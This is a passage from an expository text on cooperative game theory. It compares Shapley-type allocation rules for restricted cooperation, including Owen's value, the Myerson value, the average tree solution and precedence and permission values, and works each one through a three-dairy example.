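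Suppose dairies 1 and 2 form one group and dairy 3 stays alone. Dairies 1 and 2 split their 6 equally and dairy 3 earns nothing, so the payoffs are (3, 3, 0). They add up to 6 rather than 24 because the groups never work together. N is not feasible in this model, so efficiency applies to each group separately. Linearity and the null-player axiom hold as before.

Dairy 2 might object to receiving 3, since it could earn 12 with dairy 3 while dairy 1 has no comparable alternative. In *The proportional partitional Shapley value*, Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues (2014) keep the groups isolated but divide each group's worth in proportion to its members' Shapley values in the original game. With v({1,3}) = 0, those values are 5 for dairy 1 and 11 for dairy 2, so they split their joint worth of 6 into 1.875 and 4.125. This rule is not linear, because the proportions in a sum of two games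 are not the sums of the proportions in each game.

### Owen's two-stage division

Owen's 1977 rule lets the groups cooperate, but only as blocks. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, describe it as the Shapley value applied twice, first between the groups and then inside each one.

In the line game with groups {1,2} and {3}, and with v({1,3}) = 0, the groups are worth 6 and 0 separately and 24 together. The Shapley value of this two-player game gives 15 to the pair and 9 to dairy 3. Owen divides the 15 according to what each member would have obtained against the other group if its partner had stayed out. Dairy 2 would have shared 12 with dairy 3 and received 6, and dairy 1 would have received 0. In the game inside the pair, dairy 1 is therefore worth 0 alone, dairy 2 is worth 6 alone, and the two are worth 15 together.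 The Shapley value of this game gives 4.5 to dairy 1 and 10.5 to dairy 2, so the Owen value is (4.5, 10.5, 9).

The general formula combines the two stages. Let there be m groups, let player i belong to group B with b members, and write Q(R) for the set of all players in a collection R of r other groups. Then

φᵢ(v) = Σ_R Σ_S [r!(m−r−1)!/m!] · [s!(b−s−1)!/b!] · [v(Q(R)∪S∪{i}) − v(Q(R)∪S)],

where S runs over the sets of players in B other than i, and s is the size of S. The weights are the probabilities that arise when the groups arrive in random order and the members of each group arrive consecutively, also in random order. For the dairies this leaves the orders 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1, each with probability 1/4. The Owen value is thus one of Weber's random-order values.

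One of those orders, 3-1-2, passes through {1,3}. Owen's partition restricts how players bargain but doesn't remove any coalition, so the rule still requires a worth for {1,3}. Dairy 3 always joins either nobody or the pair {1,2}, so its payoff is the average of 0 and 18. The worth of {2,3} affects only how dairies 1 and 2 divide their 15.

*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) lists the five axioms with which Owen characterised the rule: efficiency, additivity, the null-player axiom, symmetry within unions and symmetry between unions. Symmetry within unions requires equal payoffs for interchangeable members of the same union. Symmetry between unions requires equal total payoffs for two unions that are interchangeable in the game played by the unions.

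The uniqueness proof follows Shapley's. In the scaled unanimity game c·u_T, players outside T are null and receive 0. The groups that contain at least one member of T are interchangeable as groups, so they receive equal totals, and the members of T within each group share its total equally. If T meets m_T groups, a member i of T therefore receives

c / (m_T · |B∩T|),

and additivity extends this to every game. In the line game the dividend of N is 6. Dairy 3 takes half of it, and dairies 1 and 2 take a quarter each.

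That last step shows a weakness, which Harsanyi pointed out in 1977. In the unanimity game of N all three players are indispensable, yet forming a group reduces the combined share of players 1 and 2 from 2/3 to 1/2. In the line game it reduces their total from 16 to 15. A natural repair is to weight each group by its size when the groups bargain. Levy and McLean (1989) do this with fixed weights, which gives (5, 13, 6) in the line game. Vidal-Puga (2006) lets a group's weight shrink when only some of its members take part, which gives (6, 12, 6).

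Both repairs are linear and efficient, but Vidal-Puga's violates the null-player axiom. In the unanimity game of {2,3} with the same groups, dairy 1 is null, but its presence doubles its group's weight and raises the group's share from 1/2 to 2/3. The Shapley value inside the group gives dairy 1 half of that increase, 1/12, where the axiom requires zero. Anyone who thinks a group's size gives it bargaining strength may accept this payment.

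He and colleagues weaken symmetry between unions, the axiom behind the equal split, so that it applies only to groups that are "highly mutually dependent", meaning that no member of either group contributes anything unless every member of the other is present. The unanimity game of N meets this condition, but the unanimity game of {2,3} does not, because dairy 3 can contribute without dairy 1. To cover such cases, they add an axiom, invariance across games. It applies to two games in which the grand coalition has the same worth, the same groups matter and those groups need one another. If the same members of a group matter in both games, and they also need one another, their payoffs must be equal in both.

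The dairy example shows how the two axioms work together. In the unanimity game of N, the weakened symmetry axiom and efficiency give dairy 3 one half. By invariance, dairy 3 also receives one half in the unanimity game of {2,3}, where dairy 1 is null, so dairy 2 receives the other half. He and colleagues prove that the two new axioms can replace symmetry between unions in Owen's list without admitting any other rule.

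Invariance across games is not a very intuitive fairness condition, so this theorem is more useful for showing how much symmetry Owen's proof needs than for persuading doubters. Another theorem in the same paper, closer to Young's approach, replaces additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on the marginal contributions that appear in Owen's formula. The Owen value is again the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency, symmetry within unions and the weakened symmetry between unions.

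### Myerson's communication graph

A partition can show that three dairies belong together, but not that dairy 2 connects the other two. It also puts each player in exactly one group, a restriction that much later models removed by allowing groups to overlap. Myerson's 1977 model uses a communication graph L. If the links among a coalition's members do not connect them all, the coalition splits into connected parts, called components, which act separately.

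The restricted game v^L gives each coalition the total worth of its components:

v^L(S) = Σ v(T), summed over the components T of S.

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of v^L. On the road 1–2–3, the components of {1,3} are {1} and {3}, so v^L({1,3}) = 0 + 0 = 0, and every other coalition keeps its worth. The restricted game is the same as the unrestricted line game used earlier, so the Myerson value is (5, 11, 8). The zero is the sum of the separate profits of dairies 1 and 3, not a fixed convention. If each dairy brought 10 of its own savings, v^L({1,3}) would be 20 and every payoff would rise by 10, so Hellman and Peretz's objection about savings does not apply.

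Myerson characterised the rule by two axioms. Component efficiency requires the members of each component of the whole graph to receive exactly its worth. Fairness requires that deleting a link between players i and j change their two payoffs by the same amount:

φᵢ(v,L) − φᵢ(v,L∖ij) = φⱼ(v,L) − φⱼ(v,L∖ij).

These axioms determine the dairies' payoffs. With no links, everyone receives 0. With only the link between 1 and 2, those two dairies gain equally from their 6, so the payoffs are (3, 3, 0). With only the link between 2 and 3, they are (0, 6, 6). These are also the Aumann–Drèze payoffs for the corresponding partitions. Let x be the payoffs with both links. Deleting a link must change the payoffs of the two dairies it connects by the same amount, so deleting the link between 1 and 2 gives x₁ − 0 = x₂ − 6, and deleting the other gives x₂ − 3 = x₃ − 0. Since the payoffs sum to 24, x = (5,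 11, 8).

The general uniqueness proof repeats this argument by induction on the number of links. Suppose the axioms determine the payoffs on every graph with fewer links than L. Fairness then fixes the difference in payoffs between any two linked players in L. Adding these differences along a path fixes the difference between any two players in the same component, and component efficiency fixes the component's total payoff.

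We can show that the Myerson value satisfies fairness by comparing the restricted games before and after deleting the link between i and j. The two games assign the same worth to every coalition that lacks i or j, because the link does not affect those coalitions. In the difference between the two games, only coalitions containing both players can have non-zero worth, so i and j are interchangeable and have equal Shapley values. By additivity, those values are the changes in their payoffs.

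Shapley's additivity and symmetry thus help to show that a fair rule exists, although neither is among Myerson's axioms. His axioms compare payoffs in one game on different graphs, whereas additivity compares different games on one structure. Myerson needs neither linearity nor a null-player axiom, but his rule must apply to every graph that remains when links are deleted. His argument therefore cannot be used for a single fixed family of feasible coalitions with no links to delete.

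Under fairness, a new link can still lower the payoffs of other players. Suppose a new road let dairies 1 and 3 run a round worth 6. The payoffs would become (6, 9, 9), with dairies 1 and 3 gaining 1 each and dairy 2 losing 2. In *A Value for Directed Communication Situations*, González-Arangüena, Manuel and colleagues (2008) recall Myerson's result that in a superadditive game, where separate coalitions never lose by merging, the two players who create a link never lose by it. They find that this guarantee fails in their own extension, where a link may work in only one direction and a coalition's worth may depend on the order in which its members enter.

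In 1980, Myerson replaced fairness with balanced contributions, which requires that player i lose as much when j is cut off as j loses when i is cut off. On the road, cutting off dairy 3 lowers dairy 1's payoff from 5 to 3, and cutting off dairy 1 lowers dairy 3's from 8 to 6.

Borm, Owen and Tijs (1992) bring back additivity as an axiom in a theorem for graphs without cycles, which van den Brink (2009) restates in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*. The theorem also requires component efficiency and the superfluous link property, under which deleting a link that never affects the total worth leaves all payoffs unchanged. The fourth axiom, communication ability, gives equal payoffs to the players who have links when they can earn something only all together. In the game c·u_T, the links outside the smallest connected set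 containing T are superfluous. After these links are deleted, the players in that set share c equally. Every game is a sum of games of this form, so additivity extends the result to all games.

### When the connecting player is null

In the unanimity game of N on the line, Myerson's rule gives different payoffs from every marginalist rule on the coalition digraph. The three dairies earn 1 together and nothing otherwise. Deleting either link reduces every payoff to 0, so fairness requires all three dairies to gain equally from the links, and Myerson's rule gives each 1/3. In the coalition digraph, dairy 2 is a null player in this game, so every marginalist rule gives it 0.

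Myerson's payoff to player 2 on the line, for any worths, shows where the third comes from:

φ₂ = ⅓ v({2}) + ⅙ [v({1,2}) − v({1})] + ⅙ [v({2,3}) − v({3})] + ⅓ [v(N) − v({1}) − v({3})].

The first three terms are marginal contributions on arcs of the coalition digraph. The last term is the gain when player 2 joins two separate coalitions into one. No arc corresponds to it, because every arc starts from a single coalition. This term is the whole payoff in the unanimity game and 8 of dairy 2's 11 in the line game.

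Hellman and Peretz have a consistent case for giving player 2 zero. In their model, a game specifies only the worths of admissible coalitions, and they impose Shapley's axioms, including the null-player axiom, on those games. Their standard example is an online social network in which a coalition grows by adding friends of its current members. Players 1 and 3 are then never both present without player 2, so player 2 never completes the group of three. The same reasoning gives zero to the centre of a star, a result they themselves find troubling.

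A defender of Myerson can answer that the fourth term needs no invented number, since N, {1} and {3} are all feasible. Dairies 1 and 3 operate separately until dairy 2 joins, so dairy 2 brings about the whole change from two businesses to one. Dairy 2's threat to leave, which the coalition digraph cannot represent, also supports its claim.

Myerson's rule does satisfy a null-player axiom of its own. Van den Brink calls a player superfluous if he is null in the restricted game, and the Myerson value gives such players zero. The two kinds of rule differ in which changes in worth they count as contributions. For established firms that can operate while they wait for a partner, as the dairies do, Myerson's account seems more natural. For a club that starts with one founder and admits acquaintances one at a time, the coalition digraph describes the process better. Both kinds of rule satisfy linearity,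 so that axiom doesn't favor either.

### The average tree solution

Fairness compares only the two players joined by a link, but the link also connects everyone on one side of it to everyone on the other. Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2008), in *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games*, therefore replace fairness with component fairness, which requires that removing a link cause the same average loss per player in the two resulting components.

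In the line game, the three dairies together are worth 24. The link between 1 and 2 joins {1}, worth 0, to {2,3}, worth 12, so it creates a surplus of 12. The two sides divide this surplus in proportion to their sizes, so dairy 1 receives 4 and the pair {2,3} receives 8 on top of its 12. The link between 2 and 3 joins {1,2}, worth 6, to {3}, worth 0, so it creates a surplus of 18, of which dairy 3 receives 6 and the pair {1,2} receives 12. The payoffs must then be (4, 14, 6).

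This calculation needs no induction because it doesn't use individual payoffs on smaller graphs, only the total on each side of a deleted link, which component efficiency fixes. In a graph without cycles, the number of links plus the number of components equals the number of players, so the axioms supply one independent equation per player and determine a unique rule, the average tree solution.

A more direct way to compute it uses rooted trees. Choose a player as root and direct all links away from it. The player at the far end of a directed link is a successor, and everyone further down is a subordinate. (The direction is only a device for calculation here, and models in which arcs express authority followed from 1992.) Each player receives the worth of the coalition formed by himself and his subordinates, minus the worths of the separate branches below him. The rule averages these payoffs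 over all choices of root:

| Root | Dairy 1 | Dairy 2 | Dairy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 − 12 = 12 | 12 − 0 = 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 − 0 − 0 = 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 24 − 6 = 18 |
| Average | 4 | 14 | 6 |

When dairy 2 is the root, it joins two separate branches and receives the full 24. So the average tree solution includes the same merging step as Myerson's rule, and it also gives every player 1/3 in the unanimity game of N. It never uses the orders 2-1-3 and 2-3-1, in which dairy 2 comes first, although both are feasible on the road.

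The main argument for the rule is stability. An allocation is in the core if no feasible coalition receives less than it could earn alone. Gabrielle Demange showed in 2004 that for a superadditive game on a tree, the payoffs for every choice of root are in the core, and so is their average. The Myerson value can be outside the core. Herings and colleagues use a game on the same line with v({1,2}) = 1, v({2,3}) = v(N) = 2 and all other worths 0. Players 2 and 3 can earn the whole 2 without player 1, so a core allocation must give player 1 nothing. The Myerson value is (1/6, 7/6, 2/3), while the average tree solution is (0, 5/3, 1/3). In the line game itself, both rules give core allocations, so stability does not help the dairies choose between them.

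The rules are easier to compare by how they divide a connected coalition's dividend. The average tree solution gives each member a share proportional to the number of players it represents, counting itself and the outsiders who reach the coalition through it. In {1,2}, dairy 2 represents itself and dairy 3, so it gets two thirds of the dividend of 6. The position value, which Borm, Owen and Tijs studied, gives each member a share proportional to its number of links within the coalition.

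| Rule | Dividend 6 of {1,2} | Dividend 12 of {2,3} | Dividend 6 of N | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, groups {1,2} and {3} | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | (4.5, 10.5, 9) |
| Myerson | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | (5, 11, 8) |
| Position value | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 1.5, 3, 1.5 | (4.5, 12, 7.5) |
| Average tree | 2, 4 | 8, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | (4, 14, 6) |

Representation has the awkward consequence that a superfluous link can change the payoffs. In the unanimity game of {1,2}, dairy 3 contributes nothing and the link to it is superfluous. Adding that link still changes the payoffs from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/3, 2/3, 0), because dairy 2 then represents dairy 3.

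Van den Brink shows that on graphs without cycles, the average tree solution satisfies component efficiency, collusion neutrality between neighbours and the requirement to pay superfluous players nothing. Collusion neutrality requires two neighbours' combined payoff to stay the same if they agree to contribute only when both are present. If dairies 1 and 2 collude in this way, dairy 2 no longer cooperates with dairy 3 alone, and v({2,3}) falls to 0. The combined Myerson payoff of dairies 1 and 2 rises from 16 to 18, while their combined average tree payoff remains 18. By contrast, when every coalition can form and any two players can collude, no rule satisfies efficiency, collusion neutrality and the null-player axiom together.

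Van den Brink's full characterisation adds additivity, communication ability and two further conditions to those three requirements. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2015), in *Discounted Tree Solutions*, give a shorter one for trees that resembles Weber's step-by-step analysis. They start from linearity and a null-agent axiom adapted to rooted trees, so that each payoff is a weighted sum of the player's rooted-tree contributions. On the line there are seven different contributions:

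- for player 1, v({1}) and v(N) − v({2,3});
- for player 2, v({1,2}) − v({1}), v({2,3}) − v({3}) and v(N) − v({1}) − v({3});
- for player 3, v({3}) and v(N) − v({1,2}).

The next axiom is efficiency in the indicator games of the proper cones, the two parts that remain when a link is deleted. On the line, the proper cones are {1}, {2,3}, {1,2} and {3}. In the indicator game of {2,3}, for instance, player 2 gains the weight on v({2,3}) − v({3}) and player 1 loses the weight on v(N) − v({2,3}), so the two weights must be equal. The four cones give four such equations and leave three free weights, one for each root. Full efficiency makes those weights sum to 1. Communication ability makes them equal, since each player receives the weight on his own root in the unanimity game of N. The resulting rule is the average over roots.

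The same paper discounts early arrivals, on the grounds that players who join far from the root wait longer to be paid. It multiplies worths by δ for each link between a branch and the root. With δ = 1/2 the dairies receive (6, 11, 7), and with δ = 0 the rule becomes equal division.

These calculations use only the worths of cones, and {2} is not a cone. If dairy 2 could earn 5 alone, its Myerson payoff would rise by 5/3, but the average tree solution would still be (4, 14, 6). In *Characterization of the Average Tree solution and its kernel*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) characterize the average tree solution with three axioms, without assuming linearity or efficiency. The first requires payoffs to depend only on the worths of cones, which dairy 2 would have good reason to reject if it could earn 5 alone. The second requires payoffs to stay the same when the worths of a coalition and its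 complement rise in proportion to their sizes. For example, adding 1 to v({1}) and 2 to v({2,3}) must not change any payoff. The third requires each player to receive their individual worth if every coalition is worth the sum of its members' individual worths.

If the graph has cycles, a root no longer determines a single tree, so one must choose which trees to average. Baron, Béal and colleagues (2009), in *Average tree solutions and the distribution of Harsanyi dividends*, allow any non-empty set of rooted trees that reach all the players. For a given set, they characterise the rule by efficiency, linearity and a condition on unanimity games. In the unanimity game of a coalition S, any two players' payoffs must be proportional to the number of trees in which each is the root of the smallest subtree containing S.

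The allocation depends heavily on the choice of trees. Suppose all three dairies had direct links, with v({1,3}) still 0. A depth-first search, which moves on to an unvisited neighbour whenever it can, produces chains, and averaging over them gives the Shapley value, (5, 11, 8). A breadth-first search, which visits all of the root's neighbours before going further, places both other dairies directly below the root. Averaging over these trees gives equal surplus division, with 8 for each dairy.

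## Directed graphs on the players, from 1992

The links in Myerson's graphs are mutual, so if dairies 1 and 2 are linked, each can deal with the other. But dependence is often one-sided. A trainee may need a supervisor who could work alone, and nobody can tile a roof before someone has built the walls. In 1992, two groups of authors modelled such dependence with a directed graph on the players. Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern used the arcs to limit the order in which players can join. Robert Gilles, Guillermo Owen and René van den Brink used them to show whose permission a player needs. The two models can allow the same coalitions and still lead to very different payoffs, because Faigle and Kern keep the null-player axiom and the permission model weakens it.

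### One dependence, two readings

Suppose that player 3 can take part only if player 1 does, while player 2 is free. Any coalition containing 3 must then contain 1, so

F = {∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2}, {1,3}, N}.

Algaba and van den Brink draw the arc from 3 to 1 if the dependence is a precedence constraint and from 1 to 3 if it is a need for permission. Some other authors draw precedence arcs from the earlier player to the later one, so it is safer to describe each constraint in words.

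Now suppose that only player 3 is productive, and earns 1 once player 1 is present. Under the precedence reading, player 1 always joins before player 3. Player 1 adds nothing by joining ∅ or {2}, so player 1 is null and gets 0, and player 3 gets 1. Under the permission reading, player 3 can earn nothing without player 1's consent, so players 1 and 3 are equally indispensable and each gets 1/2.

The choice depends on what the dependence between players represents. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, mention tasks that a server must process in a certain order, and a product whose parts can be removed only after other parts. There is little reason to reward an earlier task for making later tasks possible, because a task cannot refuse to take part. A manager who can refuse consent has a much better claim to a share.

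### Hierarchical strength

Faigle and Kern call an order admissible if every player joins after everyone he depends on. With three players, if player 1 must precede player 3, the admissible orders are 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3, which are the three maximal chains of the coalition digraph. The precedence Shapley value is the uniform-chain rule for this kind of family. It gives each player his expected marginal contribution when all admissible orders are equally likely.

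To characterise the rule, Faigle and Kern needed a stronger condition than symmetry. The hierarchical strength hᵢ(S) of player i in a feasible coalition S is the share of admissible orders of N in which i joins after all the other members of S. In the example, the strengths are:

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| {1,3} | 0 | – | 1 |
| N | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

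Player 1 can never come last in N, and player 2 comes last only in the order 1-3-2. The strengths in each coalition S sum to 1, because every order has exactly one last member of S.

Faigle and Kern's theorem states that the precedence Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies linearity, efficiency, the null-player axiom and the hierarchical strength axiom. The last of these requires that, for every feasible coalition S and all players i and j in S,

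hᵢ(S) · φⱼ(u_S) = hⱼ(S) · φᵢ(u_S).

In other words, the members of S must divide the unanimity game of S in proportion to their strengths.

The uniqueness proof follows Shapley's. Every game on the feasible coalitions is a sum of their unanimity games weighted by dividends, where the dividend of S is v(S) minus the dividends of the smaller feasible coalitions inside it. In c·u_S, players outside S are null and receive 0. The members of S receive c in total by efficiency, and hierarchical strength fixes the ratios between their shares, so member i gets c·hᵢ(S). Linearity extends this to all games. For existence, only the last member of S to join changes the worth in u_S under any admissible order, so the average marginal contribution over these orders gives player i exactly hᵢ(S).

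Like Shapley, Faigle and Kern originally combined efficiency and the null-player axiom into a carrier axiom. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) restates their system in that three-axiom form. In *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022) point out that the carrier axiom alone no longer guarantees that a null player gets 0, because a carrier must now be a feasible coalition. In the unanimity game of {1,3}, player 1 is null, but {2,3} cannot be a carrier because it is not feasible. The carrier axiom therefore requires only that players 1 and 3 share the total worth of 1. The hierarchical strength axiom then gives player 1 a payoff of 0, since player 1's strength in {1,3} is 0.

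Suppose the worths are those of the line game, still with v({1,3}) = 0, but dairy 3 now depends on dairy 1, which owns the only refrigerated lorry. The coalition {2,3} can no longer form, so its worth of 12 no longer counts. The dividend of {1,2} is 6 and that of N is 24 − 6 = 18. By the table of strengths, dairy 1 gets 2 from the dividend of {1,2} and nothing from that of N, dairy 2 gets 4 + 6 = 10, and dairy 3 gets 12. The payoffs are therefore (2, 10, 12), compared with (5, 11, 8) when all orders are possible. Dairy 3 gains from being dependent because the constraint makes it arrive later, when there is more to add.

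Written as a marginalist rule, the precedence Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [e(S) · e(N∖(S∪{i})) / e(N)] · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over the feasible coalitions S that i can join, and e(A) is the number of admissible orders of the players in A alone. The formula multiplies the ways to reach S by the ways to continue after i has joined.

Faigle and Kern proved that computing these numbers is #P-hard, even in games where every worth is 0 or 1. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. Kroupa and colleagues study games in which each player is a set of variables and can join only after all its subsets have joined. With four variables there are 16 players and only 168 feasible coalitions, but more than 1.5 million admissible orders.

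Their application divides the information that several input variables give about a target variable. It suits the precedence reading well because a set of variables should get credit only for information that its subsets do not already provide. Suppose two independent random bits determine a third, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Neither bit alone gives any information about the third, so the two single-bit players are null, and the player that stands for the pair receives the whole bit of information.

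### How many rules respect the order

The theorem relies heavily on the hierarchical strength axiom, which prescribes the division of every unanimity game in proportions derived from the same orders that the rule averages. Someone who doubts that all admissible orders deserve equal weight will doubt the axiom for the same reason.

Ordinary symmetry is too weak to replace it. For example, when player 1 must precede player 3 and player 2 is free, only the identity relabelling preserves the feasible family, so symmetry imposes no condition. The coalition digraph has seven arcs, and efficiency gives one balance equation for each of the five non-empty feasible coalitions, which leaves two free parameters. If the weights must be non-negative, the remaining rules correspond to the probability distributions over the three admissible orders.

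Kroupa and colleagues conclude instead that, in the general case, random-order values are only some of the linear, efficient rules that satisfy the null-player axiom and monotonicity. They describe rules by lotteries over selectors. A selector assigns each coalition's dividend to one of its top members, meaning a player on whom no other member depends. A selector whose choices are consistent corresponds to an admissible order. To support their conclusion, they construct a lottery that includes an inconsistent selector but whose resulting rule never gives any player a negative amount in a monotone game, where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

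The inference fails because two different lotteries can produce the same rule. Weber's argument carries over to precedence constraints because those four axioms make the weights a non-negative unit flow, and every such flow splits into maximal chains. Monotonicity still excludes at least one natural-seeming rule. Kroupa and colleagues show that dividing each dividend equally among the top members of its coalition can give a player a negative payoff in a monotone game.

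### Players who matter only through the order

In the unanimity game of {1,2}, players 1 and 2 are both needed and player 3 contributes nothing. Without player 3, they would receive 1/2 each. If player 3 has to follow player 1, the precedence Shapley value gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Algaba and van den Brink extend the example by adding a fourth player who must follow player 3, a fifth who must follow the fourth, and so on. With m players in all, player 1 receives 1/m and player 2 receives (m−1)/m. Player 1's payoff therefore approaches zero as m grows, even though the added players contribute nothing.

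Algaba and colleagues object to this. They call a player irrelevant if he is null and everyone who depends on him, directly or indirectly, is null too. They argue that removing irrelevant players should not change anyone else's payoff. Their hierarchical solution meets this condition by calculating strengths within each coalition from the orders of its own members only. Players 1 and 2 then each have strength 1/2 in {1,2}, while the strengths in N stay the same. The dairies' payoffs become (3, 9, 12).

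The hierarchical solution is the only rule that satisfies linearity, efficiency, independence of irrelevant players and the strength axiom applied only to the unanimity game of N. The 2017 theorem also required irrelevant players to receive nothing, but Algaba and van den Brink later showed that this follows from the other axioms. In the dairy example, the rule is still an average over admissible orders, with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. The order constraint allows other probabilities, and comparing games with different sets of players determines which ones the rule uses.

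Restricting the strength axiom to N also makes it easier to defend. Every player is equally necessary in the unanimity game of N, so any difference in payoffs must come from positions in the digraph. Algaba and colleagues also let any other measure of power in a digraph replace hierarchical strength in the definition and the theorem, provided its scores are non-negative and not all zero.

### Permission from every superior

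Gilles, Owen and van den Brink start with a game in which every coalition has a worth. Under their conjunctive approach, a player needs permission from all his superiors. He can belong to a coalition that lacks some of them, but he cannot be active in it. The restricted game gives each coalition the worth of its largest feasible subset, and the conjunctive permission value is the Shapley value of the restricted game.

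If dairy 3 needs dairy 1's permission, the active part of {2,3} is {2}, so {2,3} earns 0. The restricted game again has a dividend of 6 for {1,2} and 18 for N. This is no coincidence, since the restricted game always has the same dividends as the game on the feasible coalitions alone. The rules differ only in how they share them:

| Rule | Dividend 6 of {1,2} | Dividend 18 of N | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
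| Precedence Shapley value | 2, 4 | 0, 6, 12 | (2, 10, 12) |
| Hierarchical solution | 3, 3 | 0, 6, 12 | (3, 9, 12) |
| Conjunctive permission value | 3, 3 | 6, 6, 6 | (9, 9, 6) |

Compared with the unrestricted payoffs (5, 11, 8), owning the lorry lowers dairy 1's payoff under the precedence reading and raises it by 4 under the permission reading.

Van den Brink and Gilles characterised the permission value in 1996. They kept efficiency and additivity and used three further axioms:

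- An inessential player, who is null and whose subordinates are all null, receives 0.
- In a monotone game, a necessary player, without whom every coalition is worth 0, receives at least as much as anyone else.
- In a monotone game, a player receives at least as much as each of his direct subordinates.

The first axiom replaces the null-player axiom. A superior who produces nothing can now receive a nonzero payoff if someone below him is productive. The axioms determine the payoffs in the game c·u_T when c is positive. Anyone who is neither in T nor a superior of someone in T is inessential and gets 0. The members of T are necessary, so they all receive the same amount, and nobody receives more. Their superiors receive at least as much, and therefore exactly as much. The members of T and their superiors thus split c equally, and additivity then determines the payoffs in all other games.

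The third axiom is a strong principle of fairness to accept, because it guarantees a boss at least the payoff of a direct subordinate in every monotone game, however little the boss produces. Algaba and van den Brink give another characterisation that avoids it. Their axioms are linearity, efficiency, equal payoffs in the unanimity game of N, no effect on other players when inessential players leave, and predecessor necessity. Predecessor necessity means that no payoff changes if a player's contributions to coalitions without one of his direct superiors fall to zero. This is roughly what needing permission means, so a person who accepts the description of the workplace can accept the axiom without agreeing that bosses deserve more.

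### Permission from one superior

*An Axiomatization of the Disjunctive Permission Value for Games* (van den Brink, 1997) uses the disjunctive approach, in which a player with superiors needs permission from at least one of them. The two approaches differ only when someone has more than one direct superior. For example, a firm might have a director (player 1), two managers under the director (players 2 and 3), and a worker under both managers (player 4). Only the worker is productive and can earn 1.

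If the worker needs permission from both managers, all four players are necessary and each gets 1/4. If permission from one manager is enough, the active coalitions that earn 1 are {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and N. The restricted game is u₁₂₄ + u₁₃₄ − u_N, so the director and the worker get 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12 each. Each manager gets only 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, because either can replace the other.

Van den Brink's central axiom for the disjunctive value is a fairness condition like Myerson's. It requires that deleting a permission relation change the payoffs of the two players it links by the same amount. Suppose the firm removes manager 3's authority over the worker. The worker then needs manager 2's consent, and players 1, 2 and 4 get 1/3 each under both approaches. Under the disjunctive approach, manager 3 falls from 1/12 to 0 and the worker falls from 5/12 to 1/3, so each loses 1/12.

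In the conjunctive case, manager 3 loses 1/4 while the worker gains 1/12, so this kind of fairness fails. But the worker and the remaining manager gain the same amount, and a condition of that form characterises the conjunctive value. *Axiomatizations of Banzhaf permission values for games with a permission structure* observes that the difference between the two permission values lies in the choice of fairness property.

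### When Shapley's axioms survive a restriction

Permission structures are one way to determine the active part of a coalition. Derks and Peters, in *A Shapley Value for Games with Restricted Coalitions*, treat the general case, in which a restriction ρ assigns to each coalition S a subset ρ(S) that never shrinks when S grows and does not change if ρ is applied again. Their rule replaces every coalition in the usual Shapley formula by its active part, so player i's contribution to S becomes v(ρ(S∪{i})) − v(ρ(S)). Their axioms imply that some restriction exists and determine which one it is, so they do not have to specify ρ beforehand.

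A restriction is conjunctive if each player needs one fixed set of others to be active. Shapley's proof then works almost unchanged. For a coalition T, let T⁺ be T together with everyone its members need. The restricted version of u_T is u_T⁺, in which the members of T⁺ are interchangeable and everyone else is null. Several authors had used this fact for particular models. A 2018 theorem shows that an axiom system like Shapley's characterises the Shapley value of the restricted games if and only if the restriction is conjunctive.

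The firm with two managers shows why van den Brink needed fairness. Under the disjunctive approach, the restricted version of the worker's unanimity game is a combination of three unanimity games. The director and the worker are necessary in this restricted game. The managers are not, so they aren't interchangeable with the director or the worker, but they aren't null either. Shapley's axioms alone do not determine how a manager's payoff compares with the worker's.

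The firm's active coalitions are still closed under union, so every coalition has a largest feasible subset. The Union rule of 2011 applies the same construction to any union-closed family, whether or not it comes from a hierarchy. A companion rule first derives a hierarchy from the family, placing player i above player j when every feasible coalition containing j also contains i. It then uses the conjunctive permission value.

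*Cooperative games on intersection closed systems and the Shapley value* (Béal, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2018) studies the opposite property, closure under intersection. Every coalition S then has a closure c(S), the smallest feasible coalition containing it. The Intersection rule gives each S the worth of c(S) and applies the Shapley value to the resulting game. The rule also works when no order lets players join one at a time with a feasible coalition at every step. In one example, a feasible coalition that includes one partner of a couple must include the other.

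The Union and Intersection rules differ when player 3 depends on player 1 and only player 3 is productive. Under the Union rule, player 3 is idle when player 1 is absent, so each receives 1/2. Under the Intersection rule, player 1 is included automatically, so player 3 is always productive and receives everything, while player 1 receives nothing for consenting.

The connected coalitions on the dairies' road are closed under intersection but not under union, so the original line game is a natural test of the Intersection rule. The smallest connected coalition that contains dairies 1 and 3 is N, so {1,3} receives the worth 24. The payoffs are (9, 3, 12). Dairy 2 gets 3, down from 11 under the Myerson value, because the rule lets the other two use its road and milk without its consent.

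The Intersection rule can also credit a dairy with another's contribution. In the unanimity game of {2,3} on the road, dairy 1 never contributes anything on the coalition digraph. But the closure of {1,3} contains dairy 2, so {1,3} is worth 1 in the restricted game. Dairy 1 therefore receives 1/6, the same as dairy 2, and dairy 3 receives 2/3.

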